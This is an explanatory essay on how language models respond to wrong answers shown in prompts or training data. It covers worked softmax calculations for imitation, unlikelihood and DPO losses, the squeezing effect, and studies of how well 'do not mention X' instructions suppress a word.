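# Does showing a language model the wrong answer teach it to avoid or to produce it?

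## The ways a model can be shown a wrong answer

People who build large language models often try to prevent false or harmful answers by showing the model those same answers. A prompt may include an example of what to avoid, or simply prohibit it. Training data may contain falsehoods with a warning attached. Other training methods present a good answer and a bad one together, or lower the probability of bad answers that the model itself has produced. These methods can backfire because a language model picks up patterns from text, including the text of unwanted answers.

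### Tokens, prompts and training

A model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis* (2023) gives the example of "the capital of Germany is", after which "Berlin" might have the highest probability. To produce a whole answer, software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models* that a mechanism called attention lets each token gather information from other tokens. A word near the start of a prompt can therefore change the probabilities many sentences later.

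Australia is a harder case than Germany because its capital, Canberra, is less well known than Sydney. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3, and everything else a total of 0.1. "Sydney" is then a near miss, a wrong answer that is plausible and close to the right one. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) traces interest in near misses to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on how machines learn concepts.

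A developer who wants to lower the 0.3 can change the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it answers, or train the model further. A new prompt changes the probabilities for that one answer but not the model's weights, the learned numbers behind every prediction. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3 with instructions and worked examples in the prompt and no weight updates. Prompting and training are less distinct inside the computation. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) show that running a model with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with a small change to some of its weights. That change lasts only as long as the prompt does, so the next person to ask about Australia gets the original model.

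Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the loss, a number calculated from the model's predictions. When a wrong answer appears in training, the loss can reward it (the loss falls as the answer becomes more probable), ignore it, or penalize it.

### Wrong answers in the prompt

A negative demonstration is a wrong answer placed in a prompt as an example of what to avoid. For instance, a prompt might say "Example of a bad answer: The capital of Australia is Sydney. Now name the capital of Canada." No loss is computed and the model's weights don't change, so the example can affect the model's answer only through attention. The label "bad answer" is made of ordinary tokens, so it helps only if earlier training taught the model to avoid what follows such a label.

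The new question usually differs from the one in the demonstration, so the word "Sydney" matters less than the mistake of naming the famous city instead of the capital. Asked for the capital of Canada, a model that copies the mistake answers "Toronto", and one that avoids it answers "Ottawa". *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) lists prompts of this kind, along with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the main ways researchers have used wrong answers to improve models.

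A negative constraint is an instruction that forbids something, such as "What is the capital of Australia? Do not say Sydney." Again, no loss is computed and the weights don't change. But this time the forbidden word is a wrong answer to the user's own question, and there is no worked example to show the model what kind of mistake to avoid. Awkwardly, the simplest way to forbid a word also puts that word in the prompt.

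### Wrong answers in the training text

Imitation training raises the probability of every target token in the text shown. Developers use it first to pretrain a model on a very large collection of text, and then for supervised fine-tuning on a smaller set of prompts with good answers. The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, so the loss shrinks as that probability grows.

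Flagged text is wrong or harmful text accompanied by words that mark it as wrong or harmful. An example is "It is a common mistake to think that the capital of Australia is Sydney." The loss has no separate term for the warning, so it rewards a higher probability for "Sydney" in that position exactly as it does for every other word in the sentence. The warning can help only if the model learns to make "Sydney" likely after "it is a common mistake to think" and not elsewhere.

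It matters whether the warning comes before or after the wrong answer. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney. That is false", the model has to predict "Sydney" from an ordinary opening, before the warning appears, so the training signal on that word is the same as it would be in a text whose author believed the claim.

*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two roles that every training token plays. The token is first a target, which the model learns to predict, and then context, which the model learns to use in predicting what comes next. Loss masking leaves chosen tokens out of the training loss, which removes their role as targets but keeps their role as context. If a developer masks "Sydney" in the sentence above, the model is not trained to produce that wrong answer, but it is still trained to predict "That is false" after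 it.

*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) builds a pretraining method on this idea for toxic or copyrighted text. A second version replaces the mask with unlikelihood training, which adds a loss that lowers the probability of chosen unwanted tokens instead of ignoring them. *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025) describes a stricter kind of masking. Wrong answers stay in the text to be judged, and the only part of them that enters the loss is a closing tag with the verdict "No".

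A developer can instead mask the warning in the loss. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented token as the warning and skips the loss at every position where that token is the target. This is meant to teach the model what the warning implies about the surrounding text without teaching it to write the warning.

### Preference pairs, rewards and refusals

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one, such as the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" preferred and "Sydney" rejected. Contrastive training uses these pairs to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Some developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model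 directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the DPO loss depends on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, measured against a frozen reference copy of the model. The loss therefore penalizes "Sydney" only in comparison with "Canberra". The gap can widen because "Canberra" becomes more likely or because "Sydney" becomes less likely. It can also widen when both become less likely, provided the probability of "Sydney" drops by a larger factor, and the lost probability then goes to a third answer such as "Melbourne".

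In reinforcement learning, the model itself writes several answers to a question, a checker or a reward model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and -1 for a wrong one, applied equally to every token in the answer. A model that writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" gets -1 on every token, including the harmless ones before "Sydney". Common algorithms also shift the rewards so that they average zero across a batch, so the size of the penalty depends on the other answers' scores.

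The source of the text matters too. Suppose a search tool returns a page that wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says the loss must cover only tokens the model produced. Training should therefore ignore "Sydney" on the retrieved page but penalize it in the model's own answer.

On-policy training uses answers the current model has just produced, while off-policy training uses answers from elsewhere. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes supervised fine-tuning and most training on stored preference pairs as off-policy, and reinforcement learning on fresh attempts as on-policy. Lambert notes that people who work on preference tuning also use "on-policy" more loosely, for data from the checkpoint they started with. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) applies the word to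 pairs that raters label after the model has generated both answers. On-policy training will almost never penalize "Sydney" if the model almost never says it, but a stored pair can penalize it regardless.

Refusal examples look similar, but they usually don't contain the harmful answer. Each one pairs a harmful request with a reply that declines it. For the Australia question, the equivalent would be asking for the capital and replying "I can't help with that", without mentioning Sydney. Developers normally mask the prompt in fine-tuning, so the loss covers only the refusal, which trains the model to refuse such requests. If a developer adds the harmful answer as the rejected half, the example becomes a preference pair.

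Whether a right answer stands beside the wrong one is a separate choice in most of these settings. Only the preference pair requires one.

| Setting | Where "Sydney" appears | What the loss does with it | Right answer beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative demonstration | Prompt | No loss | Optional |
| Negative constraint | Prompt | No loss | Seldom |
| Flagged text, imitation training | Training text | Rewards it | Optional |
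| Flagged text, loss masking | Training text | Ignores it | Optional |
| Preference pair | Rejected answer in the training data | Penalizes it relative to the preferred answer | Always |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own attempt during training | Penalizes it | Only if another attempt succeeds |
| Refusal example | Usually nowhere | Has nothing to act on, and rewards the refusal | A refusal takes its place |

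### Suppression, priming and the baselines

Suppression is a fall in the probability of the wrong answer compared with a baseline. Priming is a rise in the probability of an output because it, or something like it, appeared in the context. Training can also make a wrong answer such as "Sydney" more likely when nothing like it appears in the prompt. The harm is the same as with priming, but the model has learned the answer from its training data, so the cause is in its weights.

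*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measures the effect of prohibiting a word by comparing the word's probability under a baseline prompt with its probability under the prohibition. A drop of more than 0.1 counts as suppression, but the word can still be the most likely answer. If the question is the capital of Australia and the prohibition lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.8 to 0.6, "Sydney" has been suppressed but is still the most likely answer. A lower probability for "Sydney" also doesn't guarantee a higher one for "Canberra", since the lost probability can go to any other token.

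The measured effect of showing a model a wrong answer depends on the baseline, and a fair test needs more than one. The obvious baseline is no exposure, meaning the same question or training without the wrong answer. A model that answers "Sydney" 5% of the time after a warning has improved if the rate without the warning was 30%, but has got worse if it was 2%.

A test also needs a control that shows the model the same wrong answer without the warning, to isolate the warning's effect. A model could easily do better with the warning than with the wrong answer alone, yet still do worse than if it had seen neither. A study that ran only one of these comparisons would then report success or failure depending on which one it ran. When the "warning" is a penalty in the loss, the matching control is to train on the same wrong answers as if they were correct.

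In the remaining baseline, the model is shown only the right answer. Many warnings come with a correction ("the capital is Canberra, not Sydney"), and the correction alone might explain the whole effect. For prompts, this baseline uses correct worked examples with no wrong ones. For preference pairs, it is imitation training on the preferred answers. For reinforcement learning, Zhu and colleagues split the objective into a part that rewards correct attempts and a part that penalizes wrong ones, and train models on each part separately.

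Wang and colleagues made nearly the full set of comparisons in their work on toxic text. They compared their method with a model given no added toxic documents, a model trained in the ordinary way on toxic Reddit documents, and a model trained only on the non-toxic sentences from those documents. The last comparison also helps separate the effect of toxicity from the effects of Reddit's style and subject matter, which differ from those of other training text.

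### What each kind of evidence can show

A theoretical analysis uses the loss to derive which way a training step pushes each token. It can show, without an experiment, that a given loss rewards "Sydney" regardless of the words around it. It is less able to predict how far the push carries over to rewordings of the question, or how thousands of such steps add up in a large network. Derivations also leave out parts of the training process. Zhu and colleagues analyze mainly the reward and set aside the penalties for drifting from the starting model and the limits on update size that practitioners add to keep training stable.

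Measuring the probability of "Sydney" directly can reveal a shift from 0.30 to 0.33, which would take a great many generated answers to detect. But users receive text, and a model that avoids "Sydney" as the next word might still write it two sentences later, or write "the city with the Opera House". *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), another study of prohibitions, lists this gap between probabilities and generated text among its limitations, along with its restriction to English and to forbidden concepts that fit in a single token.

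Benchmark tests score complete answers to a fixed set of problems, which is closer to what users care about, but the scores are weak evidence about causes. If accuracy changes after someone adds wrong examples to a prompt, the reason could be the errors, the correct solutions shown next to them, or clearer information about the expected format. Brown and colleagues left open whether examples in a prompt teach a model a new task or help it recognize one from training. They also had to check for contamination, meaning test questions in the training data, which can inflate a score.

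Only a training experiment can show what effect a wrong answer in the data has, because the researcher can hold everything else fixed. Yuan and colleagues insert identical corrupted tokens at identical positions and vary only whether they serve as targets, as context, or as both. Such controlled experiments are expensive, so the models tend to be small. Yuan and colleagues' models include a family with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (weights), and Wang and colleagues continued training an existing one-billion-parameter model because they could not afford to start from scratch. We can only guess whether effects at these sizes hold in the largest commercial models until someone runs the test there.

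Deployed systems offer the scale and real users that experiments lack, but rarely a control group. A commercial model has typically gone through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and its final behavior could come from any of these or from the prompt the company adds to every conversation. Companies also disclose only part of what they do. For instance, Wang and colleagues note that developers who filter toxic text out of their training data have not published their exact criteria. Developers' advice on writing prompts may rest on much private testing, but outsiders can seldom tell how much.

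## Theory: what one training step does to a wrong answer

The sign of a loss shows whether a training step raises or lowers the probability of a wrong answer, but not by how much, or which other answers become more or less likely. Because probabilities add up to one, changing the probability of the wrong answer, "Sydney", also changes the probability of the right one, "Canberra", sometimes in the wrong direction. For one question with one-token answers, we can do the calculation by hand.

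### From scores to probabilities

A language model first gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so raising every logit by the same amount changes none of them.

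A language model computes its logits with a network whose weights are shared across all questions. The simplest theoretical model replaces the network with a table that has a row for each question and a column for each answer. Each cell holds a logit that training can change without changing the others. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) uses a similar model for its proofs, a classifier with fixed features, whose logits move in the same way when it trains on a single input.

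Suppose the model answers the Australian question with "Melbourne" with probability 0.75, "Canberra" 0.15, "Sydney" 0.05 and anything else 0.05 (treated here as one answer). The wrong answer in the developer's training data is "Sydney", so the data don't include the model's main mistake, "Melbourne". Gradient descent with step size 1 subtracts from each logit the slope of the loss with respect to that logit.

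### Four losses, one step each

Imitation training on "Sydney" uses the loss $-\log p_W$, where $W$ is the wrong answer shown. The slope of this loss is $p_W - 1$ for the logit of "Sydney" and $p_i$ for every other logit. One step therefore raises the logit of "Sydney" by 0.95 and lowers each of the others by its own probability, which is 0.75 for "Melbourne" and 0.15 for "Canberra". The probability of "Sydney" rises from 0.05 to 0.196. The probability of "Canberra" also rises, from 0.15 to 0.196, even though its logit fell, because the logit of "Melbourne" fell much more.

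The crudest way to penalize "Sydney" is to reverse the same step so that it lowers the word's log-probability, which flips the sign of every logit change. The logit of "Sydney" falls by 0.95, while that of "Melbourne" rises by 0.75 and that of "Canberra" by 0.15. The probability of "Sydney" drops from 0.05 to 0.011, but "Canberra" also drops, from 0.15 to 0.095, and "Melbourne" rises to 0.866. More of the 0.116 that "Melbourne" gains comes from "Canberra", the right answer (0.055), than from "Sydney" (0.039).

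A contrastive step raises the log-probability of "Canberra" and lowers that of "Sydney" at the same time. The first change lowers every logit $i$ by $p_i$ and the second raises it by the same amount, so these terms cancel. The logit for "Canberra" therefore rises by 1, the logit for "Sydney" falls by 1, and the others stay the same. The probability of "Canberra" rises to 0.333, while "Sydney" falls to 0.015 and "Melbourne" falls to 0.612.

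The unlikelihood loss is $-\log(1 - p_W)$. Its slope with respect to the logit of "Sydney" is $p_W$, so that logit falls by 0.05. The other logits rise by $p_W p_i/(1 - p_W)$, which is 0.039 for "Melbourne" and 0.008 for "Canberra". The probabilities barely change, with "Sydney" ending at 0.046 and "Canberra" falling to 0.147.

| Step | Change in the logit of "Sydney" | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Everything else |
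|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.750 | 0.050 |
| Imitate "Sydney" | +0.95 | 0.196 | 0.196 | 0.537 | 0.072 |
| Lower the log-probability of "Sydney" | −0.95 | 0.095 | 0.011 | 0.866 | 0.029 |
| Raise "Canberra" and lower "Sydney" | −1.00 | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.612 | 0.041 |
| Unlikelihood loss on "Sydney" | −0.05 | 0.147 | 0.046 | 0.758 | 0.049 |
| Imitate "Canberra" only | −0.05 | 0.439 | 0.059 | 0.443 | 0.059 |

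The last row is the baseline in which the model sees only the right answer. It raises "Canberra" more than the contrastive step does, because imitation also pushes down "Melbourne", which the contrastive step leaves alone. But "Sydney" also rises slightly, to 0.059. In this example, adding the wrong answer makes "Sydney" much less likely.

### The unlikelihood loss and repeated text

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the unlikelihood loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. Their objective at each position adds it to ordinary imitation:

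$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr)$$

At position $t$, the right answer is $x_t$, the token that really comes next, and the wrong answers are the unwanted tokens in the set $\mathcal{C}_t$. The text before that position is $x_{<t}$. The model has weights $\theta$ and assigns probabilities $p_\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

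When "Canberra" is the true token, "Sydney" is the only unwanted token and $\alpha = 1$, the logit of "Sydney" falls by 0.10, and each term contributes half of that drop. The probability of "Sydney" still rises slightly, to 0.055, because the imitation term lowers the probability of "Melbourne" so much.

The unlikelihood penalty shrinks as the wrong answer becomes less probable. At a probability of 0.001, it would lower the wrong answer's logit by 0.001. Applied by itself to "Melbourne" instead of "Sydney", it lowers the logit by 0.75, and a single step changes the probability of "Melbourne" from 0.75 to 0.502 and that of "Canberra" from 0.15 to 0.333. The unlikelihood step always equals the crude log-probability step multiplied by $p_W/(1 - p_W)$, which is 1/19 for "Sydney" and 3 for "Melbourne".

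Such a loss suits repetition because the model usually gives a repeated word a high probability. Welleck and colleagues first trained a 16-layer model on Wikipedia articles, treating every earlier word in the passage as an unwanted token unless it was the true next word. In a second stage, the model wrote its own continuations and the loss penalized words in repeated phrases. Half of the updates in this stage still used the first stage's objective.

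They measured the share of four-word sequences in a continuation that duplicated earlier ones. When the model always picked the most probable word, the share was 44.2% after ordinary training, compared with 0.6% in human text. The first stage reduced it to 28.3% and the second to 5.8%. Under beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once, it fell from 52.3% to 1.3%. But perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text, rose slightly, from 25.64 to 26.72. Crowdworkers preferred the new model's beam-search text to the baseline's in 41 of 50 comparisons.

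Fine-tuning GPT-2 with the sequence penalty cut repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%, while a control, ordinary fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia data, cut it only to 46.0%. In another control, the loss penalized a random tenth of the words the model had generated. When the model always picked the most probable word, this reduced repetition from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when the loss penalized actual repeats. Every word generated this way is the model's top choice, so some of the benefit may come from lowering the probability of top choices, whether or not they are mistakes.

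The method also needs someone to specify the unwanted tokens. Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin point out in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) that this can be hard for a property such as toxicity, which belongs to a whole passage. They added reinforcement learning that rewarded complete continuations for low repetition. In small GPT-2 models, unlikelihood training alone left 5.6% of four-word sequences repeated, and the combination reduced this to 0.5% to 0.9%.

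### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO. For one preference pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the frozen reference copy. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective ties the model to the reference. Training averages the loss over all the pairs.

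The quantity in square brackets is the margin, $m$. A gradient step on this loss is the contrastive step from the worked example multiplied by the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. When training starts, the model is usually identical to the reference, so the margin is 0 and the weight is $\beta/2$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a step of size 1 moves the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" by 0.05 each instead of 1. The weight shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model can degenerate.

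The weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ shrinks slowly, however. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls from 0.5 to 0.1 only after the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have grown about 3.5 billion times relative to the reference. It depends on how much those odds have changed since training began, not on how unlikely the rejected answer already was. At the start, a rejected answer with a probability of one in a million gets the same push on its log-probability as one with a probability of a half. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a study of models that read both images and text, that the weight leaves too much push on rejected answers that are already fairly unlikely.

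### The squeezing effect

"Squeezing effect" is Ren and Sutherland's name for what happened to "Melbourne" when the crude penalty was applied to "Sydney". They prove that, for a softmax classifier with fixed features, penalizing one answer lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other answer. The remaining answers are not guaranteed to gain, and they tend to lose more when the distribution is concentrated on a few answers and when the penalized answer is already unlikely.

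For a small step, the worked example gives an exact rule. The change in an answer's log-probability equals the change in its logit minus the average change across all logits, weighted by probability. Putting in the logit changes from the crude penalty, an answer other than $W$ gains only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_W$$

The sum of squares grows as the distribution becomes more concentrated. Here it is 0.59, so the threshold is 0.54, and only "Melbourne" is above it and gains. The threshold would be zero if every answer were equally likely, and negative if the penalty fell on "Melbourne". In both cases, all the other answers would gain. For example, a full crude step against "Melbourne" raises "Canberra" from 0.15 to 0.202.

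A favourite can gain probability that does not come from the penalized answer. Suppose "Sydney" starts at 0.001, with the missing 0.049 moved to "everything else". One crude step still lifts "Melbourne" from 0.75 to 0.848 and cuts "Canberra" to 0.093, although "Sydney" had only 0.001 to lose. This happens because the push on the logit of "Sydney" is close to 1 however rare the answer is, and the matching boost to "Melbourne" is as large as before.

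Ren and Sutherland illustrated this with a 50-class toy classifier. When all classes were about equally likely, penalizing one spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then gave the model high confidence in classes 5 to 11. Penalizing class 11, the most likely class, mostly raised the probability of classes 6, 9 and 10. But penalizing class 42, which had a probability of about one in 100,000, raised the probability of class 11 and lowered that of every other class. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) reproduced these cases. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with three classes. After the model was trained towards one class, penalizing a second lowered the probability of both the second and the untouched third.

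Formulas for reinforcement learning have the same form. Zhu and colleagues derive that penalizing a sampled token lowers its logit in proportion to $p(1 - p)$ and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that other token's current probability. They describe this as a soft redistribution to other candidates. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the same dynamic "rich-get-richer" and says it suppresses less likely but valid lines of reasoning. Both descriptions can be right. If the penalized token was likely and a correct token is among the other likely candidates, the correct one gains. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a version of this for cases where a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. When one of those tokens is penalized, the probability it loses goes mostly to the others in the group. A correct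 token outside the group gets little or nothing.

On-policy training seldom penalizes answers to which the model assigns low probability, which is one reason to expect it to be safer than off-policy training. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, accordingly attributes squeezing to "improperly applied gradient ascent" rather than to penalties in general.

Ren and Sutherland also looked for squeezing in language models during off-policy DPO. The preferred answers, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both lost probability, a case of likelihood displacement. To find out where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probabilities of the model's most probable token at each position along the preferred answer. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), this total rose from −113 to −63. Those tokens reflect whatever the model already gave high probability to, and don't necessarily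 form a good answer.

If squeezing comes from penalizing unlikely answers, making the rejected answers more likely first should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. They fine-tuned one copy on preferred answers only and another on both preferred and rejected answers, then ran the same DPO training on each. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku judged the two copies' answers against each other. Before DPO, the copy trained on both kinds of answers won about 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% according to one judge and 60% according to the other.

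The extra stage may not be a dependable remedy. When Mouiche and Bahi tried it on a 410-million-parameter model, the log-probability of preferred answers fell by 12.2 during DPO, compared with 11.9 without the extra stage. The log-probability of unrelated answers did fall less, by 20.3 instead of 27.6.

Mouiche and Bahi's method multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks once the answer becomes unlikely. Zhang and colleagues do much the same with what they call a cooling weight. Both methods make DPO's push against the wrong answer fade as that answer becomes unlikely, as the unlikelihood loss already does. Luo and colleagues don't change the loss, but compute each gradient after slightly shifting the output layer's weights. They prove that, with a suitable shift and a small enough step, this slows the growth in probability of the answer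 the model already favours.

### Where real models differ from the table

In the table, a contrastive step always raises the right answer's probability, because no other logit rises as much. Squeezing happens only when the penalty is applied alone. DPO always pairs the penalty with a reward, so we can't explain from the table alone why preferred answers lose probability in real training.

Part of the explanation is that real answers contain many tokens. If the rejected answer is "Sydney, which has a famous harbour", every token after "Sydney" has a context that never occurs in the preferred answer. In those positions, no reward offsets the penalty's side effects. Ren and Sutherland note that the reward and penalty offset each other when the contexts are identical, but that squeezing still dominates when the contexts are dissimilar. They leave the cases in between to future work.

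Real models also share weights between answers. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of a training step on any other prediction as a product of three factors: the push from the loss, how similar the network's representations of the two examples are, and the model's current probabilities. In their introductory example, training a network that reads handwritten digits on a 4 also raises the probability it assigns to "4" for a picture of a 9, because the two digits look alike.

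For a preference pair, Mouiche and Bahi work out the consequence for the preferred answer:

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) \approx \eta\, c\,\bigl(\lVert g^+ \rVert^2 - g^+ \cdot g^-\bigr)$$

The step size is $\eta$, and $c$ is the DPO weight $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The vectors $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the directions in weight space that most quickly raise the log-probability of the preferred and rejected answers. The first term in the brackets is the benefit of training on the preferred answer. The second is the overlap between the two directions, which is often positive because both answers follow the same prompt and use the same vocabulary. If the overlap exceeds the first term, the preferred answer loses probability, even though raising that probability would lower the loss. In the table the bracket equals $1 - p_R + p_W$, where $p_R$ is the probability of the right answer, so it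 is never negative.

Shared weights can also make a penalty more useful. In Ren and Sutherland's DPO runs, rephrasings of rejected answers lost probability faster than rephrasings of preferred ones, although neither kind appeared in training. A penalty that affected only the exact wording in the data would have little practical value. But the penalty can also make good answers less likely. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, calculate how much penalizing each token of a wrong solution harms the correct solutions to the same problem. The harm depends on how similar the network's internal representations are at the penalized token and at the tokens of the correct solutions. Many of the tokens that did the most harm when penalized were parts of sound steps in wrong solutions, such as "odd", "prime" and "intersection"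 in one mathematics problem. Penalizing a nearly correct answer may therefore be especially risky, because so much of it is right.

The table is even less informative about warnings. It has one row for the plain question and another for "It is a common mistake to think that the capital of Australia is". Imitating "Sydney" in the second row, from the same starting probabilities, raises its probability there from 0.05 to 0.196 and leaves the first row unchanged, so in a table, flagged text would not affect the model's own answers. A network with shared weights can carry some of the increase over to the plain question, but the softmax arithmetic gives no estimate of how much.

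## Probability measurements: what "do not mention X" does inside a model

A ban such as "do not say Sydney" has no loss to analyze, so researchers have to measure how it changes the forbidden word's probability.

A "do not mention X" instruction can fail in two ways that people often confuse. It backfires if it makes the word more likely than it would be with no instruction. Suppression is incomplete if the word becomes less likely, but by less than the user intended. For example, a user whose instruction lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.8 to 0.6 will still see the word most of the time, even though the instruction didn't backfire. Hardly anyone will notice when an instruction backfires by raising a word's probability from 0.001 to 0.01, although that is a tenfold increase.

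A word's starting probability affects whether a study is likely to find that a ban backfires or that it suppresses the word incompletely. A ban can lower the probability of a word that starts at 0.001 by at most 0.001 but can raise it by up to 0.999, so studies that forbid unlikely words have more room to find backfiring. A word that starts at 0.80 can fall by up to 0.80 but rise by at most 0.20, so studies that forbid the obvious answer have more room to find incomplete suppression.

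### Semantic pressure

Shailesh Rana's *Semantic Gravity Wells* studies one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its main variable is the probability that the model gives a word before anyone forbids it. Rana calls this semantic pressure, written $P_0$, and sums it over variants of the word, such as different capitalizations. Each of the 2,500 prompts calls for one word, such as the end of an idiom or the chemical symbol for gold. Rana forbade the expected word and sampled 16 answers per prompt, 40,000 in all.

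The paper came out in January 2026, and Rana corrected it heavily that November. In the corrected version, the chance that the model says the forbidden word anyway is

$$p = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

where $\sigma$ is the squeezing function from the DPO loss. This gives 5% for a word with a pressure of 0, 17% at 0.5 and 45% at 1. The observed rates ran from 5% at low pressure to 44% at high pressure.

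At the high end, suppression is incomplete. The model would say such a word nearly every time without the ban, and the ban prevents more than half of those cases. At the low end, the same formula implies that the ban backfires. When the pressure $P_0$ is below about 0.058, the curve predicts that forbidding a word makes it more likely, so a word with a pressure of 0.01 would appear about 5% of the time. That inference is shaky, because a logistic curve can never reach zero and may fit badly there. The middle of the curve also rests on relatively few prompts. By the first version's count, only 391 of the 2,500 had a pressure between 0.2 and 0.8.

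In many of these prompts the forbidden word is the right answer, so a model that obeys has to give a worse or false one. When the question is the capital of Australia, a ban on the wrong answer, "Sydney", still allows "Canberra" and may be easier to obey, but the study doesn't test that case.

### Late layers, and a count that did not hold up

Rana also compared failures, where the model said the forbidden word, with successes at the same pressure. The ban's reduction in the word's probability was 0.63 smaller in failures. Part of this gap is inevitable, because the answers that define success and failure are sampled from those same probabilities. The place in the network where the two groups diverge is more informative.

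Each of Qwen's 28 layers has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Rana used the logit lens, a technique that converts a middle layer's output into a probability for every word, as if it were the last layer's output. A second technique splits the final logit into contributions from each part of the network. Both placed the divergence in the last six layers, numbered 22 to 27. There, the feed-forward parts raised the forbidden word's logit more in failures than in successes, and attention lowered it less. Rana then copied activations (the numbers that pass between layers) from a run without the ban into a run with it. The resulting changes in the word's final probability confirmed that these late layers carry the ban's effect.

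The first version of the paper classed 441 of 504 failures (87.5%) as priming failures, in which naming the word had activated it. It classed the other 63 (12.5%) as override failures, in which the ban lowered the word's probability but the late feed-forward layers outweighed this effect. A failure counted as priming if the model attended more to the forbidden word than to "do not", or if the ban raised the word's probability. In one example, the model had to complete "By the ___" without saying "book". It gave 0.30 of its attention to "book" and 0.11 to "do not", and answered "book". Rana concluded from the 87.5% that prompts should avoid naming the forbidden word.

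Some of the first version's figures cannot be right. In its example of an override failure, a ban on "Real" as the currency of Brazil, the word's probability falls by 0.92 and ends at 0.82, so it would have had to start at 1.74, above the maximum of 1.

The larger problem was that the original version didn't check how often the attention pattern occurs when the model obeys. Rana added this control in the corrected version and found the pattern in 93% of successes and 90% of failures. The model nearly always attends more to the forbidden word than to "do not", so the pattern can't explain why it sometimes disobeys. The probability test does separate successes from failures, since the ban raised the forbidden word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes.

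Backfiring does happen in this model, but it accounts for about a quarter of the failures rather than seven-eighths. Rana now describes most failures as suppression that never takes hold in the final layers, which undercuts the earlier 87.5% figure as evidence that bans mostly backfire.

### Ironic rebound and distracting text

The suspicion that bans backfire comes from psychology. In experiments that Daniel Wegner and colleagues began in 1987, people who had tried not to think of a white bear often thought of it more afterwards than people who had never tried to suppress it. Psychologists call this ironic rebound.

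*Don't Think of the White Bear* looks for a similar effect in nine language models, from GPT-2 Small to two models with about 20 billion parameters. A typical prompt asks for a text about farm animals, forbids the word "sheep", and then adds a distracting sentence about cows and pigs. The researchers measured the probability of the forbidden word after semantic distractors like that sentence, syntactic distractors, and repetition of material already in the prompt.

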